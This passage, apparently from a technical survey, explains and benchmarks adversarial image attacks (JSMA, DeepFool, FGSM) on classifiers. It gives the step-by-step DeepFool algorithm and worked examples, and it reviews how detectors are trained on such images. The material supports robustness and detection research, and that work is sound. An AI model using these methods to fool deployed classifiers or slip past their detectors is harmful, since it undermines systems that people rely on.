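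With probabilities and θ = 1, all the versions fooled the classifier on every image in the comparison. On MNIST, ordinary JSMA changed 17.9 pixels on average for the easiest target, the non-targeted version 18.8 and the maximal version 14.1. On CIFAR-10 the averages were 15.5, 18.6 and 19.1, in the same order, so the wider search did not always find a smaller perturbation. With scores instead of probabilities, ordinary JSMA changed 52.0 pixels on MNIST and the non-targeted version 20.0, a much larger difference than with probabilities.

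The maximal version takes longer because it has more options to score. Combey and colleagues ran both versions on 1,000 traffic-sign images in 43 classes. The non-targeted version succeeded on 91.35% of the images in 3,604 seconds, and the maximal version on 98.44% in 7,470 seconds.

### A trace between neighbouring pixels

Papernot and colleagues noticed a possible way to detect the images their attack produces. They squared the difference in brightness between each pair of neighbouring pixels and added up the squares over the whole image. The sum was always higher for adversarial digits than for clean ones.

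A black pixel with four black neighbours contributes nothing to this sum. Turning it white creates four differences of 1, which adds 4 to the sum. If two of its neighbours were already white, the change would create two differences and remove two, so the sum would not change. The sum therefore rises most when an attack turns scattered pixels white against a black background, and MNIST images have plenty of background.

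Papernot and colleagues caution that there is no prior reason to expect this test to be reliable in other settings. Photographs are difficult because a clean picture of gravel or grass already has large differences between neighbouring pixels. A detector also has to judge an image without seeing the original, so it needs a threshold that separates all clean images from all altered ones. Such a threshold is easier to find for digits on a plain background than for pictures of varied scenes.

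### JSMA and current sparse attacks

Recent papers treat JSMA as an early sparse attack. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) lists it among the first such methods but does not test it. The paper compares newer attacks that may change up to k pixels to any colour, counting each changed pixel once, no matter how many of its colour values change.

One of these, sparse projected gradient descent (sPGD), stores the positions and sizes of the changes separately, as *SegPAR* (2026) explains, and can revise both as it runs. Another, Sparse-RS, does not use gradients. It replaces some of the changed pixels with randomly chosen ones and keeps the swap only if it brings the image closer to a wrong label. The paper's own attack, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), uses the gradient to choose which swaps to try, but also keeps only those that help. All three can drop a pixel that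 turns out to be a poor choice, which JSMA with θ = 1 cannot do.

JSMA also never checks whether a change had the predicted effect. A derivative describes the effect of a very small change, so it may not predict the effect of a change as large as turning a black pixel white. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects of adding a pixel was only 0.10 to 0.28 on nine CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist attacks, and between −0.21 and 0.04 on five ImageNet networks. When GRS accepted every suggested swap without checking it, the share of CIFAR-10 images that survived the attack rose by 11.5 to 29.2 percentage points, depending on the network and the budget.

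Of the tested attacks, GreedyPixel most resembles JSMA. It sets pixels one at a time, in an order based on the gradient at the clean image. With a budget of ten pixels, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network still classified 36.8% of the test images correctly after GreedyPixel and 0.1% after GRS. JSMA might do better than GreedyPixel because it recomputes its derivatives after every change, but it shares the weakness of never revising a choice. Some detector research has already moved to the newer attacks. *USAD* (2026), for example, tests its detectors on L0 perturbations using sPGD with budgets of 10 to 100 pixels.

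## DeepFool: the shortest step across the nearest boundary

DeepFool looks for the smallest perturbation, measured by L2 norm, that changes the classifier's label. It estimates where the nearest decision boundary lies, moves the image there, and repeats until the label changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) introduced the attack to measure a classifier's robustness. They divided the L2 norm of each image's perturbation by that of the image and averaged the results over a test set. This measure requires perturbations close to the smallest possible, but FGSM's were often much too large, and the search by Szegedy and colleagues was too slow for large image datasets.

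### Two classes and a flat boundary

A linear classifier with two labels computes a score f(x) = w·x + b for an image x, and outputs one label if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. The list w holds one weight per pixel value, and the boundary is the flat surface where f(x) = 0. Adding a perturbation r changes the score by w·r, so the image reaches the boundary when w·r = −f(x).

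Many perturbations satisfy this equation. The shortest is parallel to w, because any part of r at right angles to w adds length without changing the score. Writing r as a multiple of w and solving for the multiple gives

r = −f(x)w / ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of w. This perturbation projects the image onto the boundary, and its length is |f(x)| / ‖w‖.

For a two-pixel image with w = (3, 4) and a score of 10, the length of w is 5, so the perturbation is −10/25 × (3, 4) = (−1.2, −1.6). This perturbation has a length of 2 and lowers the score by 3 × 1.2 + 4 × 1.6 = 10, to zero.

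### Choosing the nearest of several boundaries

With ten classes, the image's current label has nine rivals and a possible boundary with each. DeepFool estimates the distance to each boundary as

distance = score gap / ‖w‖

where the score gap is the current label's score minus the rival's, and w is now the gradient of the rival's score minus the gradient of the current label's score. The length of w is the rate at which the gap closes as the image moves straight towards that boundary.

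| | Score gap | Length of gradient difference | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival A | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Rival B | 3 | 5 | 0.6 |

Rival A has the higher score, but DeepFool moves the image towards B because B's gap closes five times as fast.

This choice is exactly right for a linear classifier, because the points with the current label form a region with flat sides, and the shortest way out is straight through the nearest side. However, the calculation ignores the limits on pixel values, so the exact answer may require a pixel value below the allowed minimum.

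### The algorithm for a network

A network's boundaries can curve, so DeepFool approximates the network as linear around the current image, takes a step, and then repeats the approximation at the new point.

1. Record the label of the clean image, and start from that image.
2. Compute every class's score at the current image, and the gradient of each score with respect to the pixels.
3. For each rival class, compute the score gap, the gradient difference w and the estimated distance.
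4. Pick the rival with the smallest distance.
5. Add the step (score gap) × w / ‖w‖² to the image.
6. If the label is still the original one, return to step 2.
7. Otherwise, add up all the steps, multiply the total by 1.02, and add it to the clean image.

The extra 2% in the last step is the overshoot. In the example above, it lengthens the step towards B from 0.6 to 0.612.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that the two-class version is a form of Newton's method, a standard way to find where a function equals zero. For example, a classifier with one input and the score f(x) = x² − 4 has a boundary at x = 2. Starting from x = 4, the method moves the input to 2.5, then 2.05, then 2.0006. The input gets closer to the boundary with each step but never crosses it, so the label never changes. Multiplying the total movement by 1.02 takes the input across the boundary, to about 1.96.

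DeepFool needed fewer than three iterations to change the label in the original experiments, and Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) report in *SuperDeepFool* that it typically needs fewer than four on more recent classifiers.

### Settings that change the images

Versions of DeepFool differ in ways that affect the images they produce. *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Pertigkiozoglou and Maragos, 2018), which tests its detectors on DeepFool images, describes the attack without an overshoot. The CleverHans version, according to the technical report by Papernot and colleagues, limits the number of iterations and has a stopping rule to prevent vanishing updates, the problem in the x² − 4 example. It also lets the user choose how many classes to test. When there are 1,000 classes, testing fewer saves time but may miss the nearest boundary.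 If the program tested only the highest-scoring rival in the example above, it would choose A and take a step of 2 instead of 0.6.

Another choice is whether to use class scores or probabilities. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025) writes the algorithm with probabilities. The boundaries are the same, because two classes that tie in score also tie in probability, but the estimated distances differ. Suppose there are two classes with linear scores, the gap between the scores is 3, and the gradient difference has a length of 5. With scores, DeepFool finds the true distance of 0.6 exactly. With probabilities, it estimates about 2.0 and moves the image far beyond the boundary, because the softmax function flattens out when one class is well ahead.

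The original algorithm also has no clipping step. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues clipped the images from their own variant to the permitted range to compare it fairly with other attacks. Clipping can undo part of a perturbation, so anyone generating training images should recheck the label afterwards.

### The L∞ version

DeepFool can also minimise the largest change to any pixel. If every pixel moves by the same amount in the helpful direction, the score gap closes by that amount times the sum of the absolute values of w, written ‖w‖₁. The program therefore picks the rival with the smallest value of (score gap) / ‖w‖₁ and takes the step

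(score gap / ‖w‖₁) × sign(w)

With w = (3, 4) and a gap of 10 to close, each pixel moves by 10/7, or about 1.43, whereas the L2 version moved one pixel by 1.6.

Each step looks like an FGSM perturbation because it changes every pixel with a non-zero entry in w by the same amount. However, DeepFool calculates the size of that change, whereas FGSM's user sets ε in advance. DeepFool also uses the gradient of the difference between two class scores instead of the gradient of the loss. After several steps, the total change may vary between pixels, as it does in the iterative gradient sign attack.

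The L2 version changes nearly every pixel too, because few entries of w are exactly zero, but it changes each pixel in proportion to its entry in w. If two entries are −0.5 and 0.0001, the first pixel changes 5,000 times as much as the second.

### Which wrong label the attack reaches

The CleverHans report classes DeepFool as an untargeted attack, because the nearest boundary determines the wrong label. Considering only one other class would make it targeted, and Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues describe a similar change to their variant of DeepFool. The perturbation would generally be longer, since the chosen class may not be the nearest.

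*Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) applies untargeted DeepFool to images that a detector has already flagged, to push them back across the nearest boundary and recover the correct label. This should work particularly well on images made by DeepFool, because the boundary they have just crossed is likely to be the nearest one.

### How sure the classifier is of the new label

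DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, so the wrong class may score only slightly higher than the original class. In the example with rivals A and B, the step of 0.612 shifts the gap by 5 × 0.612 = 3.06 in B's favor, which puts B ahead by only 0.06. If B and the original class had nearly all the probability, B would get about 51.5%. By contrast, the maxout network of Goodfellow and colleagues had very high average confidence in its mistakes on FGSM images.

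In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) describe a general trade-off between the size of a perturbation and the classifier's confidence in the wrong label, but they did not measure that confidence for DeepFool's images. Some of these images go further past the boundary than the example suggests. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues gradually shrank the DeepFool perturbations of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and checked whether they still fooled a ResNet-18 network. The share that did fell sharply only when the perturbations were down to about 90% of their original length. DeepFool's 2% overshoot accounts for only a small part of the excess length.

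Saving a DeepFool image in an ordinary eight-bit file may round away enough of the perturbation to restore the original label. On an ordinary ImageNet classifier, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found that DeepFool's perturbations had a median L2 size of 0.31, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 pixel values that this classifier takes in, a perturbation of that size would change each value by about 0.0008, around a fifth of the smallest difference that eight-bit storage can record. The real changes are uneven, so some will survive rounding.

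### Why the perturbation is not the shortest

DeepFool is greedy, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that it may not find the smallest perturbation. The smallest perturbation must end on the boundary and meet it at a right angle, and the one DeepFool finds may do neither.

A DeepFool step can go too far when the boundary is nearer than the linear approximation suggests. With the score f(x) = x² − 4, an input of 1 has to move by 1 to reach the boundary, but DeepFool's first step is 1.5. DeepFool stops once the label changes, so it doesn't correct the excess. A line search along the finished perturbation can find the point where the label changes and remove the excess. In experiments by Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, this reduced the L2 size of DeepFool's perturbations on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network from 0.19 to 0.16.

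The direction is harder to correct. Each step moves toward the boundary nearest to the current image, not the clean image, so the sum of several steps may not meet the boundary at a right angle. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the gradient at the altered image, which is 1 when the direction is ideal. DeepFool scored 0.89 on the small LeNet network but only 0.14 on ResNet-18, which corresponds to an angle of about 82 degrees. They also proved that the two-class version converges to a point on the boundary when the gradient is large enough and changes slowly enough, but the proof doesn't cover the angle.

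SuperDeepFool adds a correction to DeepFool. It runs DeepFool until the label changes, then computes the gradient difference there, which gives the direction perpendicular to the local boundary. It then returns to the clean image and keeps only the part of the perturbation in that direction. If this shorter perturbation no longer fools the classifier, the process starts again from the image it produces. On ResNet-18, the correction raised the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the perpendicular direction from 0.14 to 0.72.

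### How close DeepFool comes to newer attacks

Several later attacks find much smaller perturbations than DeepFool, usually with more computation. The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) shrinks its perturbation budget whenever it succeeds and enlarges it whenever it fails. The decoupled direction and norm attack (DDN) also adjusts the perturbation's length separately from its direction. The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) builds on DeepFool's geometry but stays close to the clean image as it searches along the boundary. ALMA, an augmented Lagrangian attack, balances perturbation size against the need to change the label.

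Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared the median L2 sizes on the scale from 0 to 1:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ordinary network | ImageNet, ordinary network | ImageNet, adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.36 |
| Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack | 0.12 | 0.21 | 1.17 |
| DDN | 0.13 | 0.17 | 1.10 |
| FMN | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| FAB | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| ALMA | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
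| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.80 |

DeepFool's perturbations were about three times as long as the best ones on the ordinary networks and 1.7 times as long on the adversarially trained one. The exact ratio is uncertain because the same paper's line-search experiment used the same type of CIFAR-10 network, and there DeepFool's perturbations had a length of 0.19, about twice that of the best.

Cinà and colleagues, some of whom had helped design DDN, FMN and ALMA, also found DeepFool well behind. They tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, with at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, and scored each by how closely it matched the smallest perturbations any of them found. A score of 100% means that an attack matched the smallest perturbation on every image. On five CIFAR-10 networks, with perturbations measured by L2 norm, DeepFool averaged 40.6% and DDN 92.9%.

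The average makes DeepFool look worse than it is against an ordinary classifier, because four of the five networks had defences. One of these defences, which hides useful gradients, cut DeepFool's score to 0.9%. On the undefended network it scored 67.2%, though DDN reached 98%. The effect is even bigger in the L∞ results. DeepFool averaged 46.8%, below the 62.9% for FGSM with a per-image search for the smallest successful ε, but on the undefended network it beat FGSM by 67.0% to 56.2%.

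DeepFool's results also depended on the software library. On the undefended network, the L2 version in Foolbox fooled the classifier on every image, while the one in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox succeeded on 78.1% and scored only 47.9%. The "DeepFool images" used to train a detector may therefore be rather different depending on the library.

Current evaluations don't always include DeepFool. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) combine seven newer attacks, including FMN, DDN and ALMA, and keep the smallest perturbation that any of them finds for each image. One of the seven, APGDmin, still sets its initial budget using a linear estimate of the distance to the boundary, similar to DeepFool's. Even the combined result is only an upper bound on the true minimum, because the attacks can't prove that no smaller perturbation would work.

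## Perturbation size, sparsity and running time compared

FGSM limits the largest change to any pixel, JSMA limits the number of changed pixels, and DeepFool tries to minimise the perturbation's L2 norm. A perturbation that is small by one of these measures can be large by the others, even for a linear classifier with four input pixels.

### Three ways to cross one boundary

Suppose the classifier multiplies the four pixel values by weights of 4, 2, 2 and 1, and an image has a score of 1.8. The image reaches the boundary when the score falls to zero. Darkening a pixel lowers the score by the change times the pixel's weight.

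FGSM darkens every pixel by the same amount. The weights add up to 9, so each pixel changes by 1.8/9 = 0.2. DeepFool changes each pixel in proportion to its weight. The squares of the weights add up to 25, so it multiplies each weight by 1.8/25 = 0.072, which gives changes of 0.288, 0.144, 0.144 and 0.072. An attack that may change only one pixel should choose the pixel with weight 4 and darken it by 1.8/4 = 0.45.

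| | Pixels changed (L0) | L2 size | Largest change (L∞) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 4 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| DeepFool | 4 | 0.36 | 0.288 |
| One pixel | 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

JSMA resembles the one-pixel attack but would usually change the image more. With θ at its usual size of 1, it would turn the chosen pixel completely black instead of darkening it by 0.45, and the standard version would also darken a second pixel.

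The gap between sparse and dense perturbations widens in larger images. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image had the same weight, an attack on a single value would have to change it 3,072 times as much as FGSM changes each one, and the L2 size of the perturbation would be 55 times as large. Real gradients are uneven, so an attack that picks the most influential values needs a smaller change. But no value can move outside the pixel range, so JSMA often has to change dozens of values.

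### DeepFool against FGSM

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with FGSM on six networks. For the relative L2 sizes below, they divided the length of each perturbation by the length of the image. For the L∞ sizes, they used the L∞ version of DeepFool and divided the largest change by the image's largest pixel value. The times are in seconds per image, measured on a GPU for the two ImageNet networks and on a laptop for the others.

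| Network | L2, DeepFool | L2, FGSM | L∞, DeepFool | L∞, FGSM | Time, DeepFool | Time, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.12 | 0.008 | 0.024 | 1.1 | 0.18 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.13 | 0.015 | 0.028 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 | 0.035 | – | – | 0.51 | 0.05 |
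| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 | 0.047 | – | – | 0.80 | 0.08 |

FGSM's perturbations were about four or five times as long as DeepFool's on the small images, and 13 and 25 times as long on ImageNet. On the MNIST version of LeNet, FGSM's perturbations were as long as the image. DeepFool took roughly four to ten times as long to run as FGSM. The older search by Szegedy and colleagues found perturbations slightly longer than DeepFool's, but took more than 50 seconds per image on the Network in Network.

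These figures exaggerate FGSM's disadvantage. DeepFool adapted its perturbation to each image, while FGSM used one ε for the whole dataset, the smallest that made the network misclassify 90% of the images. Suppose ten images need an ε of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.10. A single ε must be 0.09 to fool the network on nine of them, whereas fitting ε to each image gives an average of 0.055. The shared ε makes the perturbations 1.6 times as large in this example, even though the attack is the same.

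On a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM with the right ε and the L∞ version of DeepFool change every pixel by the same amount, apart from DeepFool's 2% overshoot. In the L∞ results, however, FGSM's perturbations were two to three times the size of DeepFool's, probably because FGSM used a shared ε and a single step. If the gradient entries follow a normal distribution, changing every pixel equally makes the perturbation only about 25% larger in L2 norm than the smallest one that changes the label. The increase is larger when a few pixels dominate the gradient.

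Overly large perturbations in training data can harm a network. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained the Network in Network for five more passes on FGSM images alone, its error rate on clean test images rose from 11.5% to 21.2%. With DeepFool images, it fell slightly to 11.2%. They suspected that FGSM's perturbations were too large, and tested this by doubling and tripling DeepFool's, which made the retrained network less robust. A large enough perturbation can turn a 1 into a 7, for example, making the original label wrong.

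### All three attacks on one network

*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017), a paper on a detection method, ran all three attacks against the same networks. It used the first 100 correctly classified images from each dataset and rounded the altered images to eight bits. Its CIFAR-10 classifier was a DenseNet with 94.84% accuracy. JSMA's target was the class after the correct one in the list of classes.

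| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Pixels changed | L2 size | Largest change | Success rate | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.7% | 0.863 | 0.016 | 85% | 0.02 |
| Iterative gradient sign | 99.3% | 0.368 | 0.008 | 92% | 0.2 |
| DeepFool | 99.5% | 0.235 | 0.028 | 98% | 0.4 |
| JSMA | 7.9% | 4.954 | 0.896 | 100% | 8.4 |

The differences follow the same pattern as in the four-pixel example but are far greater. DeepFool's perturbations had about a quarter of the L2 size of FGSM's, although their largest change was nearly twice as big. JSMA left 92% of the pixels unchanged, but the L2 size of its perturbations was 21 times DeepFool's.

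The order of FGSM and JSMA reversed on MNIST, where the L2 size was 5.9 for FGSM and 4.3 for JSMA. FGSM changed pixels by about 0.3, while JSMA changed only 4.7% of the pixels. FGSM fooled the classifier on 46% of the images. JSMA produced its target class on 71%, or on 48% when the target was the class that the classifier ranked least likely.

FGSM should change nearly all the pixels in an image, but it changed only 56% of them on MNIST, probably because the background is black. If FGSM darkens a pixel that is already black, clipping returns it to black. A detector trained on these images would therefore learn from many unchanged background pixels, which would be rare in FGSM versions of photographs.

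Xu and colleagues left DeepFool out of their MNIST tests because people could not recognise the digits in its images. The researchers believe their network's decision boundaries were too nonlinear for DeepFool's linear approximation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did not have this problem with their own MNIST networks, so anyone who plans to use DeepFool on digits should look at some of the images first.

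On ImageNet, with a MobileNet as the target, DeepFool's perturbations had an L2 norm of 0.73, compared with 3.0 for FGSM. FGSM fooled the network on 99% of the images and DeepFool on 89%.

### Fitting the budget to each image

FGSM does much better when its user searches for the smallest ε that works on each image. Carlini and Wagner did this in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, trying every wrong class as a target. For the easiest target, FGSM needed an average ε of 0.22 on MNIST and 0.015 on CIFAR-10. The L2 size of such a perturbation is at most ε times the square root of the number of pixel values, which is 6.2 on MNIST and 0.83 on CIFAR-10. DeepFool's average L2 sizes on the same networks were 2.11 and 0.85, so DeepFool's advantage over FGSM disappeared on CIFAR-10.

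FGSM remained a poor targeted attack. Even when ε could take any value, it reached a randomly chosen target in only 42% of attempts on MNIST, 51% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on ImageNet. The iterative gradient sign attack succeeded in 100%, 100% and 99% of attempts, respectively.

Monteiro, Albuquerque and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Examples Detection Based on Bi-model Decision Mismatch*, also fitted the budgets to each image. They increased the distortion until the classifier made a mistake, because images close to the originals should be harder to detect. They reported the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared changes over all the pixel values. This equals the squared L2 size divided by the number of values, n, so

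L2 size = √(n × mean squared error)

DeepFool's error of 0.00617 on MNIST, for example, gives √(784 × 0.00617) = 2.2. The L2 sizes in this table come from the same calculation:

| Attack | MNIST, mean squared error | MNIST, L2 | CIFAR-10, mean squared error | CIFAR-10, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.0213 | 4.1 | 0.00191 | 2.4 |
| Iterative gradient sign | 0.0107 | 2.9 | 0.0000334 | 0.32 |
| JSMA | 0.0124 | 3.1 | 0.000207 | 0.80 |
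| DeepFool | 0.00617 | 2.2 | 0.000100 | 0.55 |

The errors are averages over 500 images, so a few images that need large perturbations can raise the result a lot. If nine perturbations have an L2 size of 0.2 and one has a size of 2, the ordinary average is 0.38, but the formula gives 0.66. The converted sizes are therefore not directly comparable with the averages that Carlini and Wagner report.

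Every attack had a 100% success rate except JSMA on MNIST (95.6%) and DeepFool on CIFAR-10 (99.8%). In Monteiro and colleagues' own figures, DeepFool's error on MNIST was 3.5 times smaller than FGSM's and only 1.7 times smaller than the iterative attack's, although they write that it was at least ten times smaller than every other method's.

On CIFAR-10, the iterative gradient sign attack produced perturbations with a third of DeepFool's mean squared error, even though DeepFool is designed to minimise L2 size. Carlini and Wagner also found smaller perturbations with the iterative attack on CIFAR-10. It needed an average ε of 0.0078, or an L2 size of at most 0.43, about half of DeepFool's 0.85. Xu and colleagues found the opposite, with an L2 size of 0.368 for the iterative attack and 0.235 for DeepFool, but they did not search for the smallest possible ε on each image. DeepFool's reputation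 for producing the smallest perturbations therefore depends partly on how carefully ε is chosen for the attacks it is compared with.

The results for JSMA are harder to reconcile. Its L2 size on CIFAR-10 was 4.95 in the study by Xu and colleagues and 0.80 in the one by Monteiro and colleagues. Changing one value from black to white gives an L2 size of 1, so the JSMA of Monteiro and colleagues probably changed values in smaller steps. It also accepted any wrong label, while Xu and colleagues required a particular one. Combey and colleagues also found that an untargeted version of their improved JSMA had smaller L2 sizes than FGSM on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. With no limit on the number of changed pixels, it succeeded on every image, while FGSM fell well short of that even at the best ε they tried.

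FGSM and DeepFool results are hard to compare partly because they come from different kinds of attack. FGSM is a fixed-budget attack, so researchers usually report its success rate at a given ε. DeepFool is a minimum-norm attack, so they report the average or median size of its perturbations. Cinà and colleagues point out that these figures can't be compared directly, and instead plot the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly at every possible budget. For example, if DeepFool needs perturbations of size 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 to fool the classifier on four images, the curve has fallen from 100% to 25% at a budget of 0.3. Running FGSM at several values of ε, with perturbation size measured the same way, gives a second curve to compare with the first.

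### How far past the boundary the images land

Unlike FGSM, DeepFool and JSMA check the predicted label after each iteration, but changing the last pair of pixels in JSMA may still move the image some distance past the decision boundary.

The classifier's confidence in the wrong label roughly indicates how far each attack pushes an image into the wrong class. On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues measured an average confidence of 85% for FGSM, 73% for DeepFool and 43% for JSMA, compared with 92% on clean images. They adjusted the attacks' settings to raise confidence where they could, so DeepFool's standard settings may produce a figure lower than 73%.

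The order of the attacks by confidence can change with the dataset. On ImageNet, FGSM's average confidence was 64% and DeepFool's was 80%. Confidence also doesn't measure distance directly, because it can rise quickly in one direction and slowly in another.

Rounding pixel values to eight bits can undo a DeepFool perturbation. Carlini and Wagner found that rounding rarely affects FGSM at ε = 0.1, and note that JSMA avoids the problem by setting changed pixels to 0 or 255.

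### Running time

FGSM computes one gradient per image. On a CIFAR-10 network, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues counted 14 gradient computations for DeepFool, whose perturbations had a median L2 size of 0.15. SuperDeepFool reduced the median to 0.10 but needed 32 gradient computations.

A JSMA attack that changes 32 MNIST pixels takes 16 rounds. Each round computes the Jacobian for ten classes, so the attack needs 160 backward passes in addition to the search for pixel pairs. On these small images, Papernot and colleagues still produced each altered digit in less than a second.

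At the speeds Xu and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, generating a training set with one altered copy of each of 50,000 images would take about 17 minutes with FGSM, five and a half hours with DeepFool and nearly five days with JSMA. They used a GeForce GTX 1080, a graphics card from 2016. Newer hardware should be much faster, and processing many images at once would also save time.

The two slower attacks, DeepFool and JSMA, are harder to run on ImageNet. DeepFool took 60 seconds per image in the tests by Xu and colleagues, compared with 0.8 seconds for GoogLeNet in the original DeepFool paper. Differences in the software, the network and the number of classes the attack considers could all contribute to the gap. Xu and colleagues couldn't run JSMA because it needed more than their computer's 64 gigabytes of memory. A table with a row and a column for each of the image's 150,528 values would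 take about 91 gigabytes at four bytes per entry, which may explain the failure.

Carlini and Wagner did not publish exact times for their comparison. Their FGSM program attacked many images in parallel and their JSMA program did not, so the times would have depended on the implementations as much as on the attacks. Cinà and colleagues instead count forward and backward passes. They warn against counting iterations, because one attack may use two passes per iteration and another many more. Counting passes would still understate JSMA's computation, because its search for pixel pairs happens outside the network.

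### The three attacks side by side

The table covers the basic versions of the attacks, with θ = 1 for JSMA and the L2 version of DeepFool. The size and time figures come from Xu and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10.

| | FGSM | JSMA | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed | Nearly all in photographs (99.7%), fewer in digits | Few (7.9%) | Nearly all (99.5%) |
| Largest change | Equal to ε (0.016) | Up to the full pixel range (0.896) | Varies with the image (0.028) |
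| L2 size | Depends on ε (0.863) | Usually large (4.954) | Small (0.235) |
| Distance past the boundary | Uncontrolled; may go far past it or fall short | Stops at the target label, but the last pair can overshoot | Usually short |
| Targeted or not | Untargeted; a weak targeted form exists | Targeted; untargeted forms exist | Untargeted |
| Cost per image | One gradient (0.02 seconds) | A Jacobian and a pair search in every round (8.4 seconds) | Gradients for several classes, a few times over (0.4 seconds) |

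## Why and how detectors are trained on these attacks

Detector builders chose FGSM, JSMA and DeepFool mostly for practical reasons, and some of those reasons are better than others.

### Reasons for choosing them

Researchers generate adversarial images to train detectors because real attacks are too scarce to fill a training set. In the phishing case that NIST describes, researchers found only 100 adversarial examples. Metzen and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 detector on 45,000 altered images, and *NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida and Khan, 2026) used 800 for each attack on CIFAR-10. The scarcity of real examples is not a reason to choose one attack over another.

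A better argument for using these attacks is that each keeps the perturbation small by a different measure, so their images look statistically different. In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) compared clean and altered MNIST digits using the maximum mean discrepancy, a number that grows as two sets of images become less alike. It was 0.105 between two sets of clean digits, 0.603 between clean and FGSM digits with ε = 0.275, and only 0.14 between clean and JSMA digits. This variety helps only if a detector is trained on the attacks together, and none of the early detectors described below was trained on all three. Using one attack per measure also gives limited coverage, since FGSM and PGD can produce very different perturbations within the same L∞ budget.

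Software libraries made the attacks easy to run. The version of CleverHans that Papernot and colleagues describe includes FGSM, JSMA and DeepFool. *Foolbox* (2017) introduced a second library, whose attacks tune their own settings to find the smallest perturbation that works. Foolbox 2.3 also had all three attacks, but the current list includes FGSM and DeepFool without JSMA. JSMA is still available in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, where PePR's *ART Evasion Attacks* lists it as "SaliencyMapMethod". CleverHans now runs on newer software but keeps version 3.1.0, written for TensorFlow 1, in a separate folder, and anyone repeating a 2017 experiment may need that version.

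FGSM is also fast, which matters most when training uses new altered images for every pass through the data, for example with a different ε each time. At the speeds Xu and colleagues measured, generating these images for the 20 passes that Metzen and colleagues used would take about five hours with FGSM and nearly three months with JSMA.

Finally, researchers use these attacks because earlier papers did, which lets them compare results. Papernot and colleagues warn that such comparisons need a standard implementation, since a high score may only be the result of a badly implemented attack. They ask researchers to report the library version and every setting. Even a fair comparison with older detectors gives little evidence of how well a detector would work against newer attacks.

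### Training attacks in recent papers

FGSM is still in regular use, but PGD has become at least as common. In *FeatureLens* (2025), Yang, Liu and colleagues trained detectors on FGSM, PGD, Carlini and Wagner's attack, and DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial ImageNet pictures. Ben Hmida and Khan used FGSM, PGD, a variant of PGD called APGD-DLR, and three black-box attacks. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains a detector on PGD when testing it on unseen attacks.

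Training detectors on JSMA or DeepFool has become uncommon. *NCCR* (2025) trains detectors on FGSM, PGD, JSMA and a mixture of the three, and uses DeepFool only for testing. None of the other three papers trains on JSMA or DeepFool. *Learning to Verify* (2026), which tests its detector against attackers who know about it, also uses PGD, its variants and Carlini and Wagner's attack.

Some detectors need no labelled adversarial images, so their builders don't have to choose which attacks to train on. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) describes one that scores images by comparing them with a fixed set of text prompts.

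### A subnetwork that reads the classifier's activations

Metzen and colleagues' detector takes as input the activations of a frozen classifier, the values that one of its layers computes for an image. Their CIFAR-10 classifier was a 32-layer residual network that correctly classified 91.3% of clean test images. For each attack, they made an altered copy of every training image, labelled the originals 0 and the copies 1, and trained a separate small convolutional network on the activations. The attacks were FGSM, two versions of the iterative attack, and two versions of DeepFool.

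The detectors were more than 80% accurate on every attack that reduced the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and more than 90% accurate on those that reduced it below 10%. People could not see the changes to the images at any of these settings. For a given drop in classifier accuracy, FGSM images were the easiest to detect, DeepFool images were among the hardest, and the iterative attack's images fell in between.

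The best layer to attach the detector to depended on the attack. For FGSM and the iterative attack, it was a middle layer. Metzen and colleagues attribute this to the network having already extracted some abstract features there while still keeping the image's full spatial resolution. For DeepFool, it was a later layer.

They repeated the experiment on ten ImageNet classes with VGG16, an older deep network, as the classifier. DeepFool sometimes produced clearly visible distortions, so they limited its changes to 6 grey levels per pixel value. Detectors tested on the attack they were trained on were 89% accurate for FGSM, 85% for the L2 version of DeepFool and 91% for the L∞ version.

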